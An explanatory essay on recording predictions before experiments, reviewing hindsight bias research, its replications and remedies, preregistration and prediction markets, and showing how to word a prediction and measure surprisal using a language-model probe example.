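# Writing Down Predictions Before Experiments

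## What the practice is and what it protects

Writing down predictions before experiments means that a researcher records what she expects to find, and how confident she is, while she cannot yet know the result. When the result arrives, she compares it with the record. The practice ranges from a line in a private notebook to a public market where strangers bet on the outcome. The main reason for it is that people who learn how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, even if they hadn't, so a researcher can be wrong about an experiment and never notice.

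In an invented example, a researcher training a small language model decides to remove near-duplicate documents from its training text. On Monday she thinks this will help, but on Thursday the model trained on the cleaned text makes as many errors as the old one did. Over the following days she works out a sensible explanation, that the duplicates were mostly good documents and the repetition had been helping the model. When she describes the experiment to a colleague a week later, she recalls having had doubts from the start. She is not lying, since she probably did have some doubts, but she can no longer tell how strong they were.

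Suppose instead that before starting the run on Monday, the researcher wrote in a dated note that she was 80% sure removing duplicates would lower the error rate on a held-out test by at least two percentage points, because training on repeats was wasted. A week later, her explanation for the failure may well be right, but she can no longer believe that she expected the failure, because she had put its chance at only 20%.

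The 80% in her note is a credence, the probability a person gives to a statement. The two-point threshold is for resolution, which means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether a prediction came true. Without the threshold, she could call the method a success or a failure after a half-point fall, whichever suited her. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1982) repeats Persi Diaconis's observation that B.D., a subject in tests of extrasensory perception, owed much of his success to never specifying beforehand which result would count as surprising. Some coincidence is far more likely to occur than any particular one named in advance.

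### Hindsight bias and its three parts

The change in the researcher's memory is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it than before. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature that by then had more than 800 papers, gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 put Barack Obama's chances of winning the presidency at about 60%. After Obama won in November, the same voter concluded that his chances in August had been at least 80%.

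Roese and Vohs separate three parts of the bias. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the outcome was bound to happen ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen it coming ("I knew it would happen"). The researcher could fall into any of these. She might remember her 80% as nearer 50%, decide that removing duplicates from that particular text could never have worked, or come to think that someone with her experience could have known on Monday that it wouldn't work.

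Roese and Vohs attribute the parts to different sources. Memory distortion arises when people fail to retrieve their old judgement or, more often, when new information has merged with what they already knew. The sense of inevitability comes from building a causal story, and it grows stronger as the story gets better. The sense of foreseeability depends more on how easily the explanation came to mind, and on the wish to see an orderly world and to think well of oneself. People who believe they could have foreseen an outcome also tend to think it was inevitable, but believing it was inevitable only weakly affects whether they think they could have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs concede that there was still little experimental evidence for this scheme when they wrote.

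A researcher with a dated note of her prediction can correct a distorted memory by looking up what she wrote. Psychologists use the same kind of record to measure memory distortion. They keep a person's first answer, tell her the correct one, and later ask her to recall what she answered. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of someone who guesses that people use 30 muscles for talking, learns that the figure is 72, and then has to recall her guess. Participants in the experiment behind *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* also misremembered how confident they had been before a task, and their memories were biased towards how well they had actually done.

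The note bears only indirectly on whether the failure was inevitable. It shows that she did not regard failure as certain on Monday, but not whether it was in fact certain. For historical events, that question may have no answer. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, asks who can prove someone wrong for claiming that there was a 7% chance of thermonuclear war during the 1960s. Experimenters are better off than historians because they can repeat an experiment and count how often it fails.

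Foreseeability is even harder to check against a private note, because the note records only what she foresaw, not what she could have foreseen with another hour's thought. Her written reason helps a little. She mentioned wasted training but not useful repetition, so she probably gave repetition little or no thought. To learn whether she could have thought of it, she would need to know what other competent people expected, and they would also have to have written it down before Thursday.

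The researcher should still change her beliefs between Monday and Friday. Roese and Vohs report that seasoned decision makers often resist the idea of hindsight bias because they confuse it with learning from experience. They distinguish the two by the time the judgement is about. A physician may properly use a new X-ray to decide on treatment, but it is unreasonable to hold that an earlier physician, who had only the earlier X-ray, should have known what the new one shows. Similarly, the researcher ought to lower her credence that removing duplicates will help on similar text, perhaps to 30%, but she would be wrong to think that 30% was her credence on Monday. The difference between her Monday figure and the 30% is roughly what she learned from the experiment, and she can see it only if she still has the Monday figure.

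In the studies that Roese and Vohs review, hindsight bias grows with the time between an event and the judgement about it, as concrete details fade and a summary takes their place. Participants in one of these studies remembered fairly well the pattern in which they had become confident of an outcome, but dated each step too early. In a six-month project, a researcher could easily remember a doubt that arose in June as having arisen in April.

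### Surprise as evidence against one's model

The researcher's 80% came from her beliefs about how training text affects a language model, which led her to expect an improvement. When the improvement fails to appear, that counts against those beliefs. Fischhoff's 1982 essay contains the classic statement of what goes wrong if she forgets what she expected. When people try to understand past events, they also test the rules they use to interpret and anticipate the world, whether or not they mean to. If they underestimate how much the past surprised them, they test those rules very weakly and find little reason to change them.

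If a researcher misremembers her prediction, most of the evidence from an experiment can be lost even though the data are unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) writes in *Hindsight bias* that the test of a model is how much probability it assigned to what was then observed. Suppose the researcher's view gave failure a probability of 20%, and a colleague's rival view, that duplicates are often useful, gave it 60%. The failure was three times as probable on the colleague's view, so an onlooker who began undecided between the two views should now put 75% on the colleague's. If the researcher misremembers and reports having given failure 50%, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.2, and the same onlooker should put only about 55% on the colleague's view.

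A single surprise should not count for too much. If her credences are sound, one in five of the things she thinks 80% likely will not happen, and this may have been one of them. The surprise still gives her a reason to check whether the script removed the documents she thought it removed, since her expectation rested on assumptions about the code as well as about training. Someone who recalls having had doubts has no such reason. "If you feel like you knew it all along," Roese says in the Association for Psychological Science's *'I Knew It All Along…Didn't I?'* (2012), you won't stop to examine why something really happened. Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that the bias makes complete surprises rarer, and that such surprises might lead people to question their judgement.

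Explanations are a poor substitute for the missing surprise because they are easy to produce. If the cleaned text had produced a better model, the researcher would have explained that too, using her note about training wasted on repeats. She had both explanations available on Monday. In the extreme case, Yudkowsky argues in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, a person who can explain any outcome equally well knows nothing about the matter. The researcher's limited knowledge lay in her willingness to bet on one outcome over the other. Yudkowsky also suspects, in *Hindsight devalues science*, that people underrate surprises most in the fields they understand, because there they can fit a new finding into what they know. That is plausible, though the research on experts that Roese and Vohs review gives mixed results.

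In *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, Evans, Petroff and King (2026) argue for the value of surprise on somewhat different grounds. They start from information theory and hold that only surprises carry new information. This is a little too strong, since a researcher also learns something when an outcome she gave 60% occurs, and learns nothing only if she was certain of it. From the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce they take the idea that discovery begins when an anomaly conflicts with an expectation. This is why they condemn HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, in which a researcher spots an unexpected pattern, invents a hypothesis to match, and presents the pattern as what she had predicted. They write that the practice "erases surprise". They are chiefly interested in the expectations of a paper's readers, but their complaint applies equally to a researcher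 who, in good faith, misremembers what she predicted.

Econlib's *Overcoming bias is the mother of science* argues that explaining a fact afterwards is logically as revealing as predicting it, and that prediction is better only because people cheat others and themselves when they explain afterwards. On this view, a researcher with perfect memory and candour would not need to write predictions down. But she cannot tell by introspection whether she is such a person. Participants in Fischhoff's 1975 experiments were largely unaware that learning the outcome had changed their view of it.

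Charles Darwin distrusted his memory for similar reasons. In *The autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), he describes a "golden rule" of immediately writing down, without fail, any fact or thought that opposed his general results, because he had found that he forgot these far more readily than favourable ones. The rule could help only after he noticed that something opposed his results. A prediction written beforehand gives some protection even when the researcher doesn't notice a mismatch, because anyone can find it later by comparing the prediction with the result.

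### Four forms of the practice

A prediction log is a dated record that a person or team keeps of predictions and their outcomes. The researcher predicts the results of her own experiments and is often the log's only reader, so little is at stake beyond her opinion of herself. That makes it easy to be honest and also to skip the entry on a busy day.

In preregistration, researchers deposit a time-stamped study plan, often with hypotheses, before they see the data. The people who predict again run the study themselves, but reviewers and readers can inspect the plan, and the credibility of a published claim may depend on it. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, says the purpose is to let reviewers tell prediction from postdiction, meaning a hypothesis that the researcher formed or improved after seeing the results, and notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration.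 In informal preregistration, a researcher states her expectations in a dated note, message or post, without a registry or review. The Monday note would qualify, and her colleagues would find it more convincing if she had sent it to them that day.

A forecast survey asks other people to predict a study's result before they know it. In The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, economists present a platform for such surveys and seek forecasts from policymakers and practitioners as well as researchers. The organisers collect the answers and can publish them beside the result. Respondents usually risk little by being wrong, but the researchers running the study have more at stake. The forecasts show whether specialists found the result obvious in advance, which a private note cannot show. Language models now make forecasts too, and *TasteVal*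 (2026) compares their predictions of the scores of 1,173 experiments.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the prices can be read as probabilities. If traders will pay 70 cents for a contract that returns one dollar if the cleaned text lowers the error rate by two points, they collectively put the chance at about 70%. Anyone the organisers admit can trade, all participants see the price, and they usually have money at risk. The money makes it harder to settle whether the event happened, because a trader about to lose a bet has good reason to dispute vague wording that a researcher might excuse in her own log.

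## Experiments on hindsight bias and on remedies for it

All four ways of recording a prediction take some effort, at least the minute needed to write a number in a notebook. A researcher might hope that knowing about hindsight bias and resolving to be honest would be enough. Psychologists have tested that remedy and several others since the 1970s, mostly on students answering questions about wars, politics and general knowledge, and hardly ever on scientists with results of their own.

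### Judging a war with and without its outcome

Fischhoff's 1975 paper reports three experiments, all with students at Israeli universities. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and included facts in favour of each side. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely on mountain ground that suited their raids, and the British officers became cautious only after several defeats. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Three of these four outcomes were therefore false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

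Students who had read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among students who had read no outcome and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one, those who had read of an outcome thought it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students also differed in which facts they thought relevant. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' late caution at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

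Some rise of this kind can be reasonable, just as the researcher was right to revise her 80% after the failed run. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone who starts out thinking every mixture equally likely, and then draws two balls of each color, putting each one back, should think the next draw equally likely to be red or blue. If it is blue, she should now put the chance of drawing blue again at 4/7, about 57%. She is wrong only if she says she put the chance at 57% before that draw.

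Fischhoff's second experiment tested for that mistake. Eighty students read the descriptions with an outcome attached and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who hadn't known it, so the instruction made little difference. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. A reviewer who calls a result predictable makes much the same guess about what other people could have foreseen.

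In the second experiment, the effect averaged about 12 points for three of the four events but only about one point for the Gurkha war, where it was negative for two of the four outcomes. Fischhoff could see no reason for the difference apart from sampling error.

### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

The students who had to ignore an outcome were imagining opinions they had never held, but Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to remember forecasts they had made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities, and then asked which events they believed had happened.

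After two weeks, 67% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% made the expected error of remembering lower probabilities, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice when something fails to happen. If so, an experiment in which nothing changes might distort a researcher's memory less than one with a striking effect, though Fischhoff and Beyth had no data on experiments.

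Because students misremembered their forecasts, most of the surprises disappeared. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gives an event a 30% chance, is caught unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having given it 50%. She may resolve to prepare for 50% events in future, but she will still be unprepared for the next event she gives a 30% chance.

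They called this speculation. Half a century later, Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, still knew of no empirical evidence that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgements, and tried to provide some. There is therefore much better evidence that hindsight bias distorts memory than that it harms later predictions.

Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted before the trips. A little over 60% of them showed the bias, compared with about two-thirds of those who had made forecasts. The researchers found little evidence that stating a prediction protects memory of it. The forecasters had written down their numbers, but on questionnaires that they handed in and did not see again. The researcher with the Monday note would probably also misremember her 80% if she never reread it.

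### Findings that seem obvious, and their opposites

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, start from a common reaction to research, that the results were highly predictable and nobody needed to run the study. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, report that all of Slovic and Fischhoff's participants read how some experiments worked. Some then read the results, while others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment.

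The judgement about repetition probably matters more to a researcher than the judgement about surprise. A researcher who is less impressed by a finding than she should be may undervalue the person who made it. But if she also thinks the finding was inevitable, she sees less reason to repeat the experiment, even though the result of a single run may be due to luck.

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated hindsight bias in a review of research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Yudkowsky retells the demonstration in *Hindsight devalues science*, working from a psychology textbook. He first gives readers the opposite of what the research found, with a sensible reason for each claim: better-educated soldiers had more trouble adjusting than less educated ones because intellectuals were less prepared for the stresses of battle; Southerners coped better than Northerners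 with the heat of the South Sea islands because they were used to hot weather; and soldiers were keener to go home during the fighting than after it ended because they knew they might die. After telling readers that these findings were reversed, he suggests that he may have reversed them a second time, and asks whether thinking about them feels any different now that readers really don't know which version is true.

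Lazarsfeld's list shows how easily people think of reasons for a false claim. It does not show that readers misjudge what they would have predicted, since a reader may accept all five claims without having a firm opinion about soldiers. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Daphna Baratz (1983) as evidence of that misjudgment. Baratz gave college students pairs of supposed findings, one true and the other its reverse. One supposed finding was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. The students rated both the true findings and the reversed ones as what they "would have predicted".

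Researchers can detect exaggeration by reversing a finding, even when nobody recorded a forecast. The probabilities given to two statements that cannot both be true should not add up to more than 100%. Suppose one group reads that people spend a larger share in good times and says it would have put 70% on that, while a similar group reads the reverse and also says 70%. The claims total 140%, so at least one group is overstating what it would have predicted. The same check works for Fischhoff's second experiment, in which four groups each claimed to have foreseen a different outcome. The four claims add up to only 105% for the Gurkha war, but to between 134% and 155% for the other three events.

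Results seem more obvious when they come with an explanation. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong (1995) in which participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods. For each study, they read either the real result or its opposite, with or without an explanation, and they rated the explained results as more obvious. Maguire and colleagues (2011) asked people about someone who overslept on an important day. Those who read that a power cut had stopped the alarm were less surprised than those who had to think of a cause themselves. Research papers, lectures and news reports nearly always explain the results they present, so readers seldom see a finding in the form most likely to surprise them.

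In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (1980), also described by Munnich and colleagues, people read data suggesting either that taking risks helps firefighters or that it harms them, and then explained why. They kept believing what they had explained even after learning that the data were fake. A researcher who explains a result may likewise keep believing it after finding a bug in her code.

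### Replications of the founding experiments

Psychologists have seldom repeated the founding experiments on hindsight bias exactly, despite all the research on the subject. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports very close replications of two of them, which repeated the studies with new data to see whether the findings held. It also reports a looser test of whether people show hindsight bias about the replicability of hindsight bias. Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication in Brazil of the second experiment in Fischhoff's 1975 paper, and counted only one earlier published replication of that paper.

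The table's effect sizes for Chen and colleagues come from an atlas of replications maintained by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* covers their first study, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* covers their second. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The last column converts d into the chance that a random person who knew the outcome rated it as more predictable than a random person who didn't know it, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With no bias, that chance would be 50%.

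| Replication | Original experiment | Participants | d | Chance of a higher rating with the outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Study 1 | Fischhoff (1975), Experiment 2 | 890 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, Study 2 | Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), Experiment 1 | 608 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff (1975), Experiment 2 | 431 | 0.12 | 53% |

Seda and colleagues found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and concluded that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly. Their smaller sample does not explain why they disagree with Chen and colleagues. If they divided their participants evenly among Fischhoff's five groups, each group had about 86 people, and an effect of 0.60 would have been significant in roughly 97% of comparisons between two such groups. Their estimate of 0.12, from an exploratory analysis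 that pools all the comparisons, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. This interval excludes both 0.60 and zero, so their data fit a small bias better than no bias.

The choice of event could matter a great deal, since a replication of the second experiment with only the Gurkha war would use the one event for which Fischhoff himself found almost no effect. The country might matter too, although Fischhoff got similar results from English-speaking and Hebrew-speaking students. FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but this entry and the one for the Brazilian study may well describe the same data. Both studies extend the experiment to depressive symptoms, and their main results are reported in nearly the same words.

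Munnich and colleagues tested whether people show hindsight bias about research findings and whether explanations increase it, and found little evidence of either. They recruited 112 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and then 166 psychology students. The participants read about four real studies, including one on early television viewing and delayed speech. One group read no results, another read the results, and a third read the results with explanations. Among the online workers, those who did not know the results reported the most surprise for all four studies, but the difference was clearly significant for only one. Among the students, those who had the results and explanations reported slightly more surprise than those who had neither, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

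Their design probably made the bias hard to find. Before they rated their surprise, all participants had to explain how the opposite result could have come about, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. The group that did not know the results had also explained why the real result might occur, which could have made that result seem more likely to them too. The groups were small, with about 37 people each in the first experiment and 55 in the second. A comparison of two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.40, the figure Chen and colleagues obtained, only about half the time.

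In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff reports that later studies found the bias in many experimental and real settings, with practical consequences in fields such as clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering. The effect is therefore hard to dismiss as a quirk of one story about Nepal. But its size is much less certain than its existence, so a researcher has no good basis for assuming that her own memory shifts by ten points.

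### How the memory changes

In his 1975 paper, Fischhoff proposed that people try to make sense of an outcome as soon as they hear of it, by fitting it together with everything else they know. They do this so effortlessly that they don't notice their view has changed. He also considered whether people reason backwards from the outcome and so overlook other ways things might have gone, as someone who solves a maze from the exit may never see the wrong turnings. Another possibility was that they start from a probability of 100% for the reported outcome and adjust it down too little. He preferred the first idea because it most easily explains why people don't notice the change.

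Sense-making fits the experiments on explanations well, but it fits less well with hindsight bias about bare numbers, where there is little to explain. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) had 292 people estimate the populations of countries. Participants later misremembered their estimates as closer to the truth if they had received relevant feedback, whether direct or indirect, but not if they had received irrelevant feedback or none. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023), people who learned the true values of some objects showed hindsight bias about their earlier estimates of other objects of the same type, and also got better at estimating new ones.

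These results suggest that people forget their old estimate and reconstruct it from what they know now, rather than remembering it and shifting it toward the right answer. If the same is true in research, a researcher could misremember her prediction for one experiment after seeing only the results of a similar one. To know what she believed at the start of a series of experiments, she would have to write down her predictions for all of them before looking at the first result.

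Forgetting alone does not produce hindsight bias. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976), people assigned probabilities to answers to general knowledge questions, then tried to recall those probabilities after an hour of other tasks. Those who did not learn the right answers in between recalled 66% of the probabilities exactly, and their mistakes showed no bias in either direction. Those who did learn them recalled 53% exactly, and 72% of their mistakes made them look more knowledgeable than they had been. On average, they remembered giving a right answer 18 percentage points more than they had if the original probability was below 50%, but hardly any more if it was above. Their memories therefore changed most for the questions they had got wrong, which are the most useful to remember accurately.

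One of the questions was about Aladdin's nationality, and the right answer was Chinese. People who had not seen the answer gave it a probability of 13% on average. Those who were then shown the answer remembered having given it 25%, and others, who saw the question and answer together, thought they would have given it 32%. People did not admit that they could never have known the answer, even though it was so surprising.

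### Warnings and imagined opposites

In the same report, Fischhoff tested whether instructions could reduce hindsight bias. He gave 109 volunteers 27 questions with the right answers marked, and asked them to respond as if they had not seen the answers. One group received only this instruction. A second group also read that the work was very important and was asked to give it as much attention as they could. The third read an explanation of the bias with a worked example, and advice to think of reasons the wrong answer might have seemed right.

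People who had not known the answers assigned the correct ones a probability of 53% on average. The group with no extra instruction claimed that they would have assigned 62%, as did the group told to try harder, and the group warned about the bias claimed 63%. Fischhoff's review of the next half-century of research also reports that warning people has no discernible effect. This is what one would expect if people have lost their old estimate and are reconstructing it from what they now know, since a warning does not remove the new knowledge.

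Making people argue for the opposite result works somewhat better. Slovic and Fischhoff asked participants who knew a result to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way. Munnich and colleagues report that this reduced the bias but did not remove it. Similar advice had no effect on the volunteers in the 1976 experiment. Perhaps producing an argument for the other side helps more than being told to produce one, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

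How easily the opposite case comes to mind also matters. Sanna and colleagues (2002), as summarised by Munnich and colleagues, returned to the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to give two thoughts about a different outcome came to see it as more likely, but those who had to give ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they took their own difficulty as a sign that it was far-fetched. A researcher who asks herself for one or two ways her experiment could have failed may become a little less certain that its success was inevitable, but insisting on a complete list could make her more certain than before.

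Another approach is to restore the viewpoint that people had before they knew the outcome. M. F. Davies reported success with this in a 1987 paper, *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*. Fischhoff says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". A researcher who wrote down her reasons along with her prediction has less to reconstruct, because she can reread what she was thinking before the experiment.

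### Predicting before seeing the answer

A written prediction might also work by making the result more surprising. Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge (2018) tested this in *When generating a prediction boosts learning*, combining tests of learning with measurements of the pupil, which widens for a second or two after an unexpected event. People's pupils widened more at unexpected answers when they had made an explicit prediction first. When people saw the answer before saying what they would have predicted, they showed hindsight bias.

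Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, gave 90 facts of the form "X out of 10 animal species are insects" to school pupils aged 10 to 14. For half of the facts, the pupils predicted X before they saw it. For the other half, they saw X first and then said what they would have predicted. A memory test followed each half. Predicting first made no significant difference to how many numbers the pupils remembered overall, but it changed which ones they remembered. After predicting first, they did best on the facts closest to their predictions and those furthest away. When they gave their expectations afterwards, they remembered a fact less well the more it differed from what they said they had expected.

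The experiment also measures hindsight bias. The pupils' predictions missed the true number by 2.36 on average. When they said afterwards what they would have predicted, their answers missed by 1.63 on average, about a third less.

That shrinkage complicates the result about memory. The researchers measured unexpectedness from a real prediction in one condition, and in the other from what pupils claimed, with the answer in view, that they would have predicted. If pupils moved their claims closest to the truth for the facts they had taken in best, well-remembered facts would look expected and poorly remembered ones would look unexpected, even if surprise had no effect on memory. The sample was also small, because a Covid lockdown stopped the experiment early and left only 23 pupils to analyse. Pupil dilation did not predict what they later remembered. In a second experiment, with 28 university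 students who always predicted first, a stronger pupil dilation response to highly unexpected numbers was associated with better memory for them.

Predicting also makes people more curious. In *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning*, learners reported high curiosity about more facts when they predicted the number than when they thought of an example. They remembered the facts they were curious about better, but predicting again did not improve their memory overall. People also seem to learn more from mistakes they made confidently. In an experiment by Butterfield and Metcalfe, described in *Predicting as a learning strategy*, students answered trivia questions, rated their confidence and then saw the correct answers. Five minutes later, they remembered the corrections better for mistakes they had made with high confidence than for those made with low confidence.

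There is some evidence that researchers who commit to a prediction will pay more attention when it fails. This evidence comes from experiments that used isolated facts and tested memory within a single session. The participants did not have to decide whether to give up a theory, and they had not spent months hoping for a particular answer.

### The one test on working scientists

The participants in nearly all of this research were students, schoolchildren, paid volunteers or online workers. The main exception is a study by Blank and colleagues (2026), which Rubin quotes at length in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters of their research at conferences how expected their results seemed in hindsight. If preregistration protects researchers from hindsight bias, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected.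 The correlation between preregistering and finding the results expected was −0.01, where 0 means no relation. With 351 people, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.11 and 0.09, so any relation is likely to be weak.

Blank and colleagues write that the result surprised them at first, and that psychologists seem to have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. On the project's University of Portsmouth page, *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, they state flatly that preregistration was unrelated to hindsight bias, which goes further than their measure allows. They asked presenters how expected the results were only afterwards, and had no earlier forecasts to compare with the answers. A presenter may have called a result expected because she had in fact expected it, not because of hindsight bias. Researchers also choose whether to preregister. If they do so more often for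 hypotheses they feel sure of, preregistered results would seem more expected for that reason, which could hide a protective effect.

The study still counts against the assumption that depositing a plan is enough by itself. So does the Nixon experiment, in which people who had stated their forecasts misremembered them about as often as others misjudged what they would have said. A stronger test would apply Fischhoff and Beyth's method to scientists. The scientists would assign probabilities to the results of their own experiments and try to recall those probabilities months later, some with their notes in front of them and some without.

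## How to state a prediction and measure the surprise

A scientist can check her memory of what she expected against her notes only if she wrote down a definite prediction. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents which sentences are true. She plans to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the text the network is processing. Before starting, she writes, "The probe should work pretty well on new topics." If the probe then labels 76% of sentences correctly, she can call that a success because guessing would give 50%, or a failure because she had hoped for 90%.

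### The parts of a usable prediction

She could have written this instead:

> 3 March. I will train a probe on the activity at layer 12 of the model while it processes 4,000 sentences about cities. I will then test the probe on 1,000 sentences about chemistry, half of them true, and measure the percentage it correctly labels as true or false. My credences are 0.10 for under 60%, 0.25 for 60% to under 80%, 0.50 for 80% to 95%, 0.10 for over 95%, and 0.05 for something else. The first complete run counts. If we find a bug by 31 March, the first run after we fix it counts instead. If we have no valid figure by then, the outcome is "something else". I expect 80% to 95% because an earlier probe scored 91% on new sentences about cities, and I think the change of topic will lower the score by a few points.

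*Question writing and submission guidelines*, a guide for people who submit questions to the forecasting website Metaculus, gives a simple test for such wording, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The question writer imagines handing the question to a clairvoyant and asks whether she could say definitively what happened. If she foresaw the 76%, she could say that the result fell in the second band, but not whether the probe worked "pretty well".

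The outcomes must exclude one another and cover every case, so that exactly one of them happens and the credences add up to 1. For example, a score of exactly 80% is possible with 1,000 test sentences, and it would fall in two bands if the researcher wrote "60 to 80%" and "80 to 95%" without saying which included it.

"Something else" covers whatever the researcher has failed to imagine, and people often give it too little probability. In *The "Other" Option*, Steinhardt recalls predicting which basketball player would average the most points per game in a certain week. He named five stars and left 23% for everyone else. Ja Morant, who was not on his list, came first, and Steinhardt decided that he should have left 60 to 70%. He found that over 18 weeks of an earlier season, even a list of that season's six best scorers would have missed the weekly leader eight times. But the researcher's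 four bands cover every possible accuracy, so her "something else" includes only the cases in which she gets no valid accuracy at all, and 0.05 may be enough. She can check by counting how many of her recent experiments ended that way.

The resolution rule specifies which number counts. Metaculus advises question writers to leave little room for discretion, settle borderline cases in advance and say what happens if the expected data source fails. A researcher also needs a strict rule because she runs the experiment herself. If any run could count, she could keep adjusting the probe until it reached the band she favoured. The allowance for bugs leaves a similar but smaller loophole. To close it, she has to search for bugs as hard after a welcome result as after an unwelcome one.

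Even a precise measurement may miss what the researcher wants to know. The probe could score 90% by using the word "not", if it appears more often in the false sentences, and that score would be little evidence of whether the model keeps track of truth. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its literal wording differs from what it was meant to ask, but accepts a proxy that is informative enough about the intended question. Metaculus recommends replacing a broad question with several specific ones. Instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, one might ask whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, and whether the dollar will cease to be the leading reserve currency. The researcher could likewise add a second prediction about chemistry sentences in which "not" is equally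 common in true and false statements. Even careful predictions can be hard to resolve, as at least one public prediction about interpretability was.

If her prediction is wrong, her reason for it helps her decide what to check. After a score of 55%, she would check whether the earlier 91% was sound and whether changing the topic lowers the score more than she thought. The date matters because she has to write the note before she sees anything informative, including a small trial run.

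### Surprisal and expected surprisal

Once the result is in, she can measure how surprising it was by her own lights. Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave beforehand to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of an outcome's probability adds one bit. To find her expected surprisal, she multiplies each outcome's surprisal by her credence in it and adds the products, for a total of 1.88 bits.

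| Accuracy | Credence | Surprisal (bits) | Credence × surprisal | Surprisal minus 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.33 | +1.44 |
| 60 to 80% | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| 80 to 95% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.88 |
| Over 95% | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.33 | +1.44 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.22 | +2.44 |

Comparing bits of surprise to coin tosses makes them easier to grasp, as *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* suggests for a related statistical measure. Two bits is the surprise of getting two heads in a row from a fair coin, and 3.32 bits is a little more than the surprise of getting three.

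If the probe scores 70%, the result carries 2 bits of surprise, close to the 1.88 bits the researcher should expect on average given her credences. She may still be disappointed, because she thought the next band up was twice as likely. A score of 55% carries 3.32 bits, well above her average, and she had given only a 25% chance to getting a result at least that surprising.

Surprisal must be compared with its average because improbable things happen all the time. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, recount an example that Warren Weaver gave in 1948. There are more than 635 billion possible bridge hands of thirteen cards, all equally likely. Every hand therefore carries about 39 bits of surprisal, yet an ordinary one surprises nobody. The expected surprisal is also about 39 bits, so surprisal minus expected surprisal is zero. The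 statistician I. J. Good later proposed this difference as an index of surprise.

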